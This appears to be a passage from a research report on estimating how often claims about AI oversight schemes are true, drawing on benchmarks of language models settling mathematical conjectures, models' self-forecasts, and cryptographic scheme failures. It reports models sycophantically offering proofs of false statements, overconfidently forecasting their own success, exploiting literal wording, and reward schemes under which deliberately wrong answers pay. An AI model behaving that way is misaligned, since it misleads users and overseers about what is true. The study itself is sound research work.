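In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) built a collection called OpenConjecture from mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv, most of them posted since February 2026. They used language models to pick out 1,924 conjectures that a paper's authors proposed as open. They then chose 200 papers at random and one conjecture at random from each, so papers with many conjectures did not get extra weight.

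OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the first attempt at each conjecture. It received the whole paper and had to return a proof, a counterexample or a report that it had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that were still open, starting from the failed attempts, and the newer GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever remained. The median cost of an attempt was $0.97 in the first pass, $0.41 in the second and $1.71 in the third.

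The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems, because the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the solver. Nine of the proofs also concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later preprint.

| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Proofs as a share of both |
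|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 (24.5%) | 33 (16.5%) | 40% |
| Second | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 11 (9.3%) | 42% |
| Third | 92 | 6 (6.5%) | 11 (12.0%) | 65% |
| All | 200 | 70 | 55 | 44% |

With each pass, the chance of finding a counterexample to a still-open conjecture roughly halved. The chance of finding a proof fell and then partly recovered. By the third pass, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by almost two to one.

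The counterexamples also became harder to find. A model classified about 60% of those from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six required a choice that a routine search would probably miss.

The third pass produced only 17 results, so its higher share of proofs could partly be luck. If each result still had a 41% chance of being a proof, the rate in the first two passes combined, 11 or more of the 17 would be proofs about 4% of the time. The third pass also used a stronger model, which may be better at proofs.

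### How many of the 200 are true

Of the 125 proposed results, all accepted as correct in the figures below, 44% are proofs. The share of conjectures that are true also depends on what one assumes about the 75 that are still open.

| Assumption about the 75 open conjectures | Share of all 200 that are true as written |
|---|---|
| All are false | 28% |
| They have the same mix as all 125 results | 44% |
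| They have the same mix as the third pass | 52% |
| Only three are false | 64% |
| All are true | 65% |

The assumption that only three are false comes from extending the sequence 49, 15, 6, in which each number is roughly a third of the one before. If that continued, later passes would find about three more counterexamples in total. This counts only counterexamples that such models can find, and some false claims, like the Mertens conjecture, have no known counterexample.

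Leaving out the results that failed review would hardly change the 44%, because proofs and counterexamples failed at similar rates in the first two passes and none failed in the third. But it would widen the range of possible answers to between about 24% and 71%.

Jenne and colleagues point out that some conjectures in papers are problems that people have tried and failed to solve, while others are problems that nobody has attempted, so even a perfect count would mix the two. A new claim about an oversight scheme usually has not been attempted, so a developer can learn a lot from a first attempt that costs about a dollar, since the first pass settled 41% of the sample.

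### Why settled claims mislead

Suppose 700 of 1,000 open claims are true. In one year, researchers prove only 10% of the true claims but refute 60% of the false ones, because many false claims have simple counterexamples.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Settled in the first year | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Still open | 630 | 120 | 84% |

A forecaster who took the base rate from the settled claims would give each open claim a credence of 0.28. Their expected Brier score on the open claims would be 0.45, compared with 0.13 for someone who said 0.84 and 0.25 for Ben, who always says 0.5. The forecaster counted the settled claims correctly, but erred in applying that rate to claims that are still open because the methods that settled the others failed on them.

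In general, if a fraction b of the claims are true, a true claim has a chance t of being proved, and a false one has a chance f of being refuted, then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{settled})=\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f},\qquad P(\text{true}\mid\text{open})=\frac{b(1-t)}{b(1-t)+(1-b)(1-f)} .$$

Both equal b only when t = f. A track record shows how many claims people have proved and refuted, but not t and f separately, so calculating b from it requires a further assumption.

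In the second year of the example, the easy counterexamples are gone. If researchers refute 10% of the remaining false claims (12) and prove 10% of the remaining true ones (63), proofs make up 84% of the year's results, up from 28% the year before, even though the claims themselves are the same. The share of proofs among OpenConjecture's results also rose.

The form of the toy claim about H makes an early refutation more likely than an early proof, and the reverse is true of claims that some debate protocol exists, so a base rate that combined the two kinds of claim would be wrong for both.

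### Conjectures about whole-number sequences

The OpenConjecture results depend on a language model's judgement that an argument is correct. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids this by stating every conjecture in the proof language Lean and requiring a computer-checked proof of the conjecture or its negation. Its 492 conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database where contributors record sequences of whole numbers and guesses about them.

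A team at Google DeepMind assembled a collection that is less random than OpenConjecture. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures and had a language model choose 500 that looked interesting, weren't famous and seemed suitable for automated proof. It later dropped eight for technical reasons. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the remaining 492.

With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100. The share a model settled rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

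Together these two models settled 153 conjectures. Adamczewski lists the verdicts for the 100 that cost the most, of which the models proved 76 and refuted 24. The list leaves out the 53 cheapest, so it would be a mistake to use 76% as a base rate. In other runs on the random subset, roughly half of the results were refutations. If refutations made up even 40% of the 153, there would be about 61, and about 37 of those would be among the 53 cheapest.

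Refutations become more common again at the expensive end of the list. They account for 8 of the 50 results that cost between about $3 and $11, and for 16 of the 50 that cost $12 or more. Some of the expensive ones needed a very large number. For example, take the greatest common divisor of n with each of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, add these up, and then add 1. Thomas Ordowski conjectured in 2014 that n divides the result only if n is 1 or a prime. The model found that the conjecture fails at

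$$n = 23{,}492{,}890{,}653{,}051 = 3\times37\times43\times42{,}307\times116{,}341 .$$

Some false claims look true for a long time because their counterexamples are remote. This weakens the case for thinking that nearly every claim that survives easy attempts at refutation is true. For an oversight scheme, a remote counterexample might be a strategy that only a very capable system would find.

### Problems chosen for their difficulty

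*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used well-known conjectures rather than obscure ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were open. He turned them into 68 claims for a model to prove or refute in Lean. Five models made one attempt at each claim, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra proved one and refuted one, and the other four models settled none.

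Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with much larger budgets, brought the total to three proofs and two refutations. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. If these five results were a random sample, they would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of such conjectures being true. But the sample isn't random, because it includes only conjectures that one model could settle. The number solved by anyone had reached 17 by October 29, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

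One of the refuted claims is a 1931 conjecture of Erdős about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. He thought the largest number, N, could never be less than some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) give a fraction of one half, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fixed fraction exists. The best known lower bound on N is a constant times 2ⁿ/√n, so the claim may have failed only narrowly, like the 3SUM hypothesis.

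The benchmark also shows how much a base rate depends on wording. One famous problem is to find how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. To fit the prove-or-refute format, Adamczewski and Bloom split the problem into three claims, "exactly 5", "exactly 6" and "exactly 7". At most one of these can be true, so the base rate for this group is at most a third. If they had instead asked whether each number was wrong, the base rate would have been at least two thirds.

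OpenAI's October release has the same complication. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the release's 372 results, or 21%. The other 79% were not necessarily conjectures that turned out true, because a general proof can refute a claim as well as establish one. A base rate is meaningful only if the claims are framed in a comparable direction, for instance if they are all claims that a scheme is safe.

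### False as written

Many of the counterexamples to OpenConjecture's claims were suspiciously simple, such as a network with a single point, the trivial group (which has only one element) and a ring of five points. The models had instructions to read each conjecture in its intended spirit. Even so, some answers included a note that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", then a small wording change that would rescue it.

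A conjecture can be false only because its statement omits a minor condition. For example, in any network of two or more points, at least two points have the same number of links. If someone forgets to write "two or more", the claim is false, because a network with one point doesn't have two points. This counterexample is correct but irrelevant to the networks anyone cares about.

In research papers, the missing condition is often harder to see because it may appear many pages earlier or be something every specialist assumes. According to a model's review, one counterexample in algebraic geometry seemed to exploit a missing hypothesis and did not refute the intended conjecture. Jenne and colleagues report that reviewers attributed a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes to imprecise wording.

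Judging conjectures by their intended meaning instead of their exact wording could change the majority from false to true. If 20 of the 70 counterexamples depended only on a slip in wording, and the 20 intended conjectures were all true, then 75 of the 125 settled conjectures (60%) would be true as intended, compared with 44% as written.

Errors in translating a conjecture into Lean can make it too easy to prove as well as too easy to refute. One conjecture in the OEIS collection gave the largest number of regions into which n five-pointed stars can divide the plane. The Lean version left out the geometry and defined the number of regions so that it could never exceed the conjectured maximum. The model proved this version from that definition alone.

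Soon after Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) to OEIS contributors, the contributors found errors in the other direction. Antti Karttunen noticed that a supposed refutation of his own conjecture relied on confusing two sequences. Another conjecture was about every positive whole number, but its Lean version also included 0, and the model refuted that version by taking n = 0.

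Adamczewski advised scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. This is a sensible first filter, since a badly translated statement is often easier to settle than the original. But it isn't reliable, because the proof about stars cost $10.

Even a computer-checked proof doesn't show that the problem was formalized correctly. Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

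### Two versions of an oversight claim

The toy claim covers questions of every length. Suppose the judge can't read questions shorter than ten characters and, for those, picks the second speaker, who is dishonest. The dishonest speaker then wins on every short question, so the claim is false as written. A developer who never asks such short questions could restrict the claim to questions of ten characters or more, and that version might be true.

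The reverse is more dangerous. Someone formalising the claim might define the judge as a program that never accepts a false answer. The honest side would then win by definition, much as the number of regions stayed below its maximum in the problem about stars. The claim would have a short, valid proof, but the developer would learn nothing from it about a judge that makes mistakes.

The 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate was false as written, but a corrected version holds, so anyone who gave up on the scheme when the original was refuted would have done so too early.

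A developer who learns that a formal claim has been refuted should therefore check how before lowering their credence in the intended claim to 0. Suppose that 30% of refutations in some area exploit only a slip in wording, that half of the intended claims in those cases are true, and that the other 70% of refutations also refute the intended claim. Before the developer sees the counterexample, their credence in the intended claim should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It should rise to 0.5 if the counterexample involves only questions shorter than ten characters, and fall to nearly 0 if the counterexample is a strategy that beats the honest side on ordinary questions.

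A forecaster's score also depends on whether a claim is judged as intended or as written. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to a claim that is true as intended but false as written, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the intended version and 0.81 for the written one. A lab that tests a forecaster on claims about oversight should therefore score the two versions separately. A proof checker can eventually settle the formal statement, but people have to judge whether it captures the property the lab needs.

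## A language model's forecasts about 100 open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to forecast whether it would settle each of 100 open conjectures, and then had it attempt all of them. Gasarch's polls only asked mathematicians to choose a side, but the model had to give numbers, so its forecasts can be scored.

### From 100 conjectures to 87

On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films. Half were to be little-known and half moderately well known. Khaitan and colleagues told the model to include only conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. For each one it gave a probability, between 0.50 and 0.99, that it would find a complete proof or a counterexample. It worked on the list until September 1, with web search,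 computation and several copies running in parallel. A separate copy checked each claimed answer, and the successful ones also have computer-checked proofs in Lean. (Some of these proofs assume standard geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.)

Eight of the 100 conjectures were already settled when the model gave its forecasts. The model had settled two itself while writing the list, and other people had settled six, five of which the list wrongly described as open. Khaitan and colleagues also removed two conjectures that the model had answered only as literally written. One was the equation with a parameter that could equal zero. The other left out a requirement that certain weights be whole numbers, and the model built its counterexample from planes with fractional weights. Jenne and colleagues found the same kind of counterexample in their random sample. Three more entries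 didn't state a clear true-or-false question.

That leaves 87 conjectures, of which the model settled nine. The exclusions make little difference to the scores. With all 100 entries and 13 successes, the Brier score is 0.346 instead of 0.351.

### Six times too high

The model's forecasts averaged 0.617, which implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures. It settled nine of them (10.3%).

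| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's habit of always saying 0.5 would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, well ahead of the model's 0.351. A forecaster who somehow knew the overall rate and gave it every time would have scored

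$$\frac{9}{87}\times\frac{78}{87}\approx 0.093 .$$

Nearly all of the model's avoidable penalty is miscalibration. When its forecasts are grouped by band, its miscalibration is 0.267, its discrimination is 0.010 and the uncertainty is 0.093. The identity from the first section then gives 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. The missing 0.001 comes from differences within bands and rounding.

The model often treated a promising reduction as a proof. It gave its highest forecast among the 87, 0.90, to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities. Proving those inequalities was the hard part, and the model couldn't do it. It gave 0.85 to a conjecture about a soap-film-like surface. It reduced that conjecture to the signs of two quantities but didn't determine them, which was again the hard part.

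The request may have added to the model's overconfidence. The model had to find 100 conjectures with a forecast of at least 0.50, and about a fifth of its forecasts were exactly 0.50, which looks like rounding up to fill the quota. But selecting conjectures by their forecasts can't by itself make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. If 60% of all conjectures given 0.6 come true, discarding every conjecture given less than 0.5 doesn't change that percentage.

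### Good ranking, bad probabilities

The forecasts gave some indication of which conjectures the model would settle. They averaged 0.70 for the nine it settled and 0.61 for the 78 it didn't.

The AUROC, which here compares each of the nine settled conjectures with each of the 78 others (702 pairs), was 0.714. Random guessing would get 0.5.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the model had subtracted 0.5 from every forecast, all 702 comparisons would have been unchanged, and so would the AUROC of 0.714. But the average forecast would have been 0.117, close to the true rate, and the Brier score would have fallen from 0.351 to about 0.088. Like Cora, the model ranked claims much better than its Brier score suggests.

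Someone with time for only a few conjectures could use the ranking to choose among them. Of the 17 with a forecast of 0.75 or more, the model settled four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). But Khaitan and colleagues didn't record how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If it spent more on those with high forecasts, that alone would make the ranking look more accurate.

The evidence for any ranking ability is also weak, since the nine successes came from about six ideas. One argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links in an analysis of the 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random ranking.

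Among those 92 conjectures, the model settled eight of the 46 little-known ones and one of the 46 better-known ones. Ranking them only by whether they are little-known is much cruder than using the model's forecasts but does about as well, with an AUROC of 0.716 compared with 0.718. The forecasts may still add information, because their AUROC within the little-known half is 0.730. In the better-known half, the only conjecture the model settled had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest allowed.

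### Correcting the forecasts

Recalibration replaces a forecaster's numbers with the frequencies observed for similar forecasts in the past. The most obvious method here is to replace each forecast with the share of conjectures in its band that were settled. A forecast in the 0.50s or 0.60s becomes 0.05, and one in the 0.70s becomes 0.18. The top band contains only one conjecture, so it has to be merged with the band below it, and a forecast of 0.80 or more becomes 0.33. A simpler correction subtracts the average error, 0.51, from every forecast.

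Testing a correction on the data used to make it usually makes it look better than it is. A fairer test is to leave out each conjecture in turn, calculate the correction from the other 86, and apply it to the one left out.

| Forecast | Brier score on the same 87 | Brier score when each conjecture is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share settled, every time | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Model's forecast minus 0.51 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
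| Share settled in the band | 0.084 | 0.096 |

The band correction scores best on the original data but worst in the fairer test, where it does worse than the constant forecast. It relies on bands with only one to three successes each, so a single result changes it a lot. Subtracting a constant still improves the score, but only by 0.006.

Either correction could fail badly on other conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with a similar name, settled 41% of the random OpenConjecture sample on its first pass. Nobody recorded forecasts for that sample, but if they had averaged 0.6, subtracting 0.51 would have given a predicted success rate of 9%.

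It would be safer to carry over the strength of the signal and estimate the base rate afresh. Six of the nine settled conjectures had forecasts of 0.7 or more, as did 20 of the 78 others, so such a forecast multiplies the odds of success by

$$\frac{6/9}{20/78}=2.6 .$$

In geometric analysis, this forecast raises the probability from a base rate of 0.10 to 0.23. In a field with a base rate of 0.41, the same forecast would raise it to 0.64, assuming the factor of 2.6 also holds there, which nobody has checked. A developer would still need a base rate for claims about oversight schemes.

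A correction for one model's overconfidence may also fail for another model. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. Each model's correction from the first benchmark would have been off by only 2 or 3 points on the harder one, but applying Qwen's correction to GLM would have made GLM's forecasts much too low.

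Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that all the models they tested were overconfident about their own success, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this ranking. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their own past failures, but others didn't adjust.

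### High forecasts for false conjectures

Everything so far concerns the chance that one model would settle a conjecture, not the chance that the conjecture is true. For example, the model gave its three highest forecasts, 0.99 each, to conjectures that its list already marked as solved, and all three conjectures are false.

One of the conjectures, by Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum, was that every convex body in any number of dimensions has a weighted surface area below 2, where points count less the further they are from the centre. The model disproved it by finding that a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 has a weighted area of about 2.011. No cube in eight or fewer dimensions exceeds 2. A reader who took the forecast of 0.99 as a credence in the conjecture would therefore have been almost certain of a false claim.

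The forecasts are about whether the model itself would settle each conjecture, so the three of the 87 that other people settled after August 12 count as failures.

### Models that prove false theorems

No published study seems to have scored a language model's stated probabilities that open conjectures are true. In the closest tests, models are asked to prove false statements.

For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model altered each problem to make it false but plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the results, leaving 504. One original problem was to find all functions on the very large whole numbers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function satisfies this equation, although none does.

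GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still offered a proof of the false statement 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with whatever the user asserts. Changing the prompt and retraining the models each reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

The models also did worse on harder problems. GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions of theorems it could prove, and 47.7% of the false versions of theorems it couldn't. The gap was smaller for some models, and almost zero for GPT-OSS-120B. This is worrying for open conjectures, because a model usually can't prove either the conjecture or its negation.

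*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test made of false mathematical statements. Its makers altered results from the abstracts of research papers posted between February and April 2026, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it.

These scores make it possible to work out how much a claimed proof should affect someone's credence. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and a model claims to prove a fraction r of false statements. Even if it also claims to prove every true one, the credence after a claimed proof is only

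$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,r}=\frac{1}{1+r} .$$

| Model | False statements it claimed to prove | Highest credence that a claimed proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 0.51 |

A claimed proof from either of the last two models is close to worthless until somebody checks it. All four models have had successors since, and the reliability of such claims can change quickly, as it did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

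Neither test measures credence directly. Both prompt the model for a proof, which suggests that one exists. BrokenArXiv also contains only false statements, so a model that refused to prove anything would get full marks. Adding the original statements and asking for the probability that each statement is true would fix both problems, although a model might still recognise the altered statements by their style.

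A neutral question does seem easier, at least for elementary statements. In a small pilot, *FormInv* (2026) asked eight models whether five false theorems, such as "every integer from 2 upwards is prime", were true. Some models were biased towards "true", but the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, made no mistakes. A student could find counterexamples to these theorems in seconds, so the result is weak evidence about open conjectures.

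### Calibration and coherence on other questions

Models can be well calibrated when a question has an answer they can work out. In Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding to the nearest whole number, which gives 85. Nearly all 15 models were accurate and suitably confident on the mathematics questions.

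The questions also covered spatial reasoning, exact words from books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. Across all four types of question, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. But a model's confidence in a calculation it has just done differs from a forecast about research it hasn't started, so good results here don't rule out errors like those in geometric analysis.

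We can't test whether a forecaster's probabilities for open conjectures are calibrated until we know which conjectures are true. We can still test whether the probabilities are coherent, because that only requires checking that they are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

Li, He and Li (2026) ran this check in *Beyond Calibration* on 480 pairs of questions about short texts and medical research. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum of each pair's probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and 0.293 when they came from its first word of output. With the second method, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

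*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the incoherence of a model's forecasts about stock returns by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. This profit grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could make it ten times larger. Mathematical claims have very rich logical connections, so it may be hard for a model to forecast them coherently.

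Correcting an incoherent pair of forecasts improves the score whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a conjecture and 0.5 to its negation. The total is too high by 0.2, so take 0.1 off each, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. If the conjecture is true, the two Brier penalties together fall from 0.34 to 0.32. If it is false, they fall from 0.74 to 0.72. In general, if the original forecasts are p and q, the saving is

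$$\frac{(p+q-1)^2}{2} .$$

A lab could run similar checks today on claims about an oversight scheme. For example, the toy claim for all question lengths implies the toy claim for length 100, so a predictor that gives the general claim a higher probability has made a mistake. Such checks are easy to pass, though, since a predictor could do so by giving 0.5 to every claim and its negation.

### Training models to report their confidence

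Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$\text{reward} = y-(q-y)^2,\qquad y=1 \text{ if the answer is right, otherwise } 0.$$

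After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an accuracy of 72.7% on three mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as the 72.9% it reached with the ordinary reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate across bands of forecasts, fell from 0.26 to 0.10. (The calibration error for the 87 conjectures was 0.513.) AUROC rose from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.67.

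The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On five sets of questions outside mathematics, the calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after ordinary training. The model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

The exact form of the reward matters a great deal. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward under this scheme is

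$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so a better answer always earns more. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), and the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. With double the penalty, it is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so on hard questions a deliberate wrong answer is again the better choice.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. When they trained a small model with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. With double the penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems, but on another it fell to almost zero from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty. They also designed rewards that avoid this collapse and tilt a model towards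 overconfidence or underconfidence. A lab that considers a false assurance worse than a missed opportunity could choose rewards that favour underconfidence.

These rewards score a model's confidence in its answers to questions with known answers. To train credences in conjectures, a developer would have to use conjectures that somebody has already settled. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, 28% of the settled claims were true and 84% of the open ones were, so a model trained to perfect calibration on the settled claims could be off by 56 percentage points on the open ones.

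## Cryptographic schemes: how often security claims fail

An oversight scheme, like a cryptographic scheme, has to hold up against an opponent, whereas a conjecture about soap films does not. This is why designers of cryptographic schemes publish them and invite other people to break them. Cryptographers have kept a record of claims that schemes are secure for decades. They weren't writing about AI oversight, so the comparison is this report's, and it is only as good as the resemblance between the two kinds of claim.

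### Two claims of the same form

A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures. The standard security claim lets an attacker choose messages, see the user's signatures on them, and then try to forge a signature on a new message. Here it is next to the toy claim about H:

$$\forall \text{ efficient attackers } A:\quad \Pr[A \text{ forges a signature}]\ \text{is negligible}$$

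$$\forall \text{ efficient strategies } D:\quad \Pr[D \text{ beats } H] \le 1/3$$

One successful attacker refutes either claim. A failed attack proves nothing about the attackers who haven't tried yet.

Cryptographers can't currently prove the first claim for any scheme, because the proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Instead, they assume that some problem is hard and argue that breaking the scheme would mean solving it. The assumption can turn out to be unreliable. A 2012 proof of "very strong hardness guarantees" for one popular problem assumed that certain problems about ideal lattices (grids of points with extra algebraic structure) are hard. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein writes that no expert today would advocate relying on that assumption.

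The comparison therefore suits oversight claims that rest on unproved assumptions, as several of debate's open claims would in practice, but not the proved theorems about debate, which can fail only if the proof contains a mistake.

### The record of a competition

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for cryptographic schemes that would resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round. Bernstein, who had entered schemes of his own, counted the failures in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He called a submission broken if its smallest proposed version turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys.

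| Submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Submissions that survived about a year of public attack failed roughly half as often. NIST's selection didn't lower the failure rate further. If NIST chose only submissions still unbroken, then only two of the 20 unbroken submissions it passed over have failed, or 10%.

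This has at least two possible explanations. NIST wanted speed and small keys as well as security, and designers often make schemes faster and keys smaller by adding structure that an attacker can exploit. Also, people prefer to attack schemes that might become standards, so the 10% may be low only because hardly anyone looked at the others. Bernstein warned that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

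Schemes that advanced further did only slightly better. Fifteen reached the third round in 2020, and by August 2022 attackers had broken at least three of them, or 20% (Rainbow, GeMSS and SIKE).

NIST called for more signature schemes in 2022. It accepted 40 candidates and kept 14 after the first round (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). After 18 months of further evaluation, NIST announced nine survivors on May 14, 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*), and one of them, HAWK, lasted another 76 days.

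### SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK

SIKE, a scheme that let two parties agree on a secret key, was based on an idea from 2011 and had unusually small keys. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on tens of millions of real connections. On July 5, 2022, NIST kept it for a fourth round, calling it an attractive candidate. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Attempts to repair the scheme failed. The trial connections stayed protected because each also used an older method.

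Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was broken after 17 years. In 2020 NIST had named it one of three signature finalists, the group it thought most likely to be ready for standardization soon. Later that year Ward Beullens found attacks that lowered its security. In February 2022 he published another, which recovered a key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow was a variant of Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which 25 years of study had weakened only marginally by 2024.

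HAWK, first published in 2022, failed less completely. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, a signature scheme that NIST had already selected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had passed two rounds and two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, then found a much better attack. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

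The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For HAWK-512, the estimated number of logic-gate operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to 2^108. Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, but NIST's lowest security category requires about 2^143, so the security claim was false. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove most of the reasons to use HAWK. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken.

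### Warnings without numbers

Alagic and colleagues had expressed doubts about HAWK in 2024, writing that its security arguments used elements "not as well-studied" as Falcon's. But they asked for more analysis of 11 of the 14 remaining candidates, including UOV, so the warning did little to set HAWK apart. They also gave no probabilities.

NIST's next report, in May 2026, distinguished more between the schemes. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted a sentence from the report that singled out HAWK and SQIsign for their "relatively novel security assumptions". A forecaster who had trusted those two less than the other seven would have made better forecasts.

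There was also more specific evidence. In 2025 Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker who could find a certain hidden structure could badly weaken HAWK. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find it. From then on, a coherent forecaster could be no more confident in HAWK's security claim than in the claim that attackers couldn't find the structure. Van Gent now thinks only one modest step had been missing.

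### From a failure rate to a credence

The simplest way for a developer to set a starting credence for a new scheme that has been reviewed is to take the 36% failure rate of the schemes NIST chose, which gives a credence of 0.64. This assumes attackers have already found every flaw in those schemes.

Suppose instead that a fraction f of the chosen schemes have a flaw, and that each year attackers have a chance λ of finding it if they haven't already. After t years the share of schemes known to be broken is

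$$f\,\bigl(1-(1-\lambda)^t\bigr).$$

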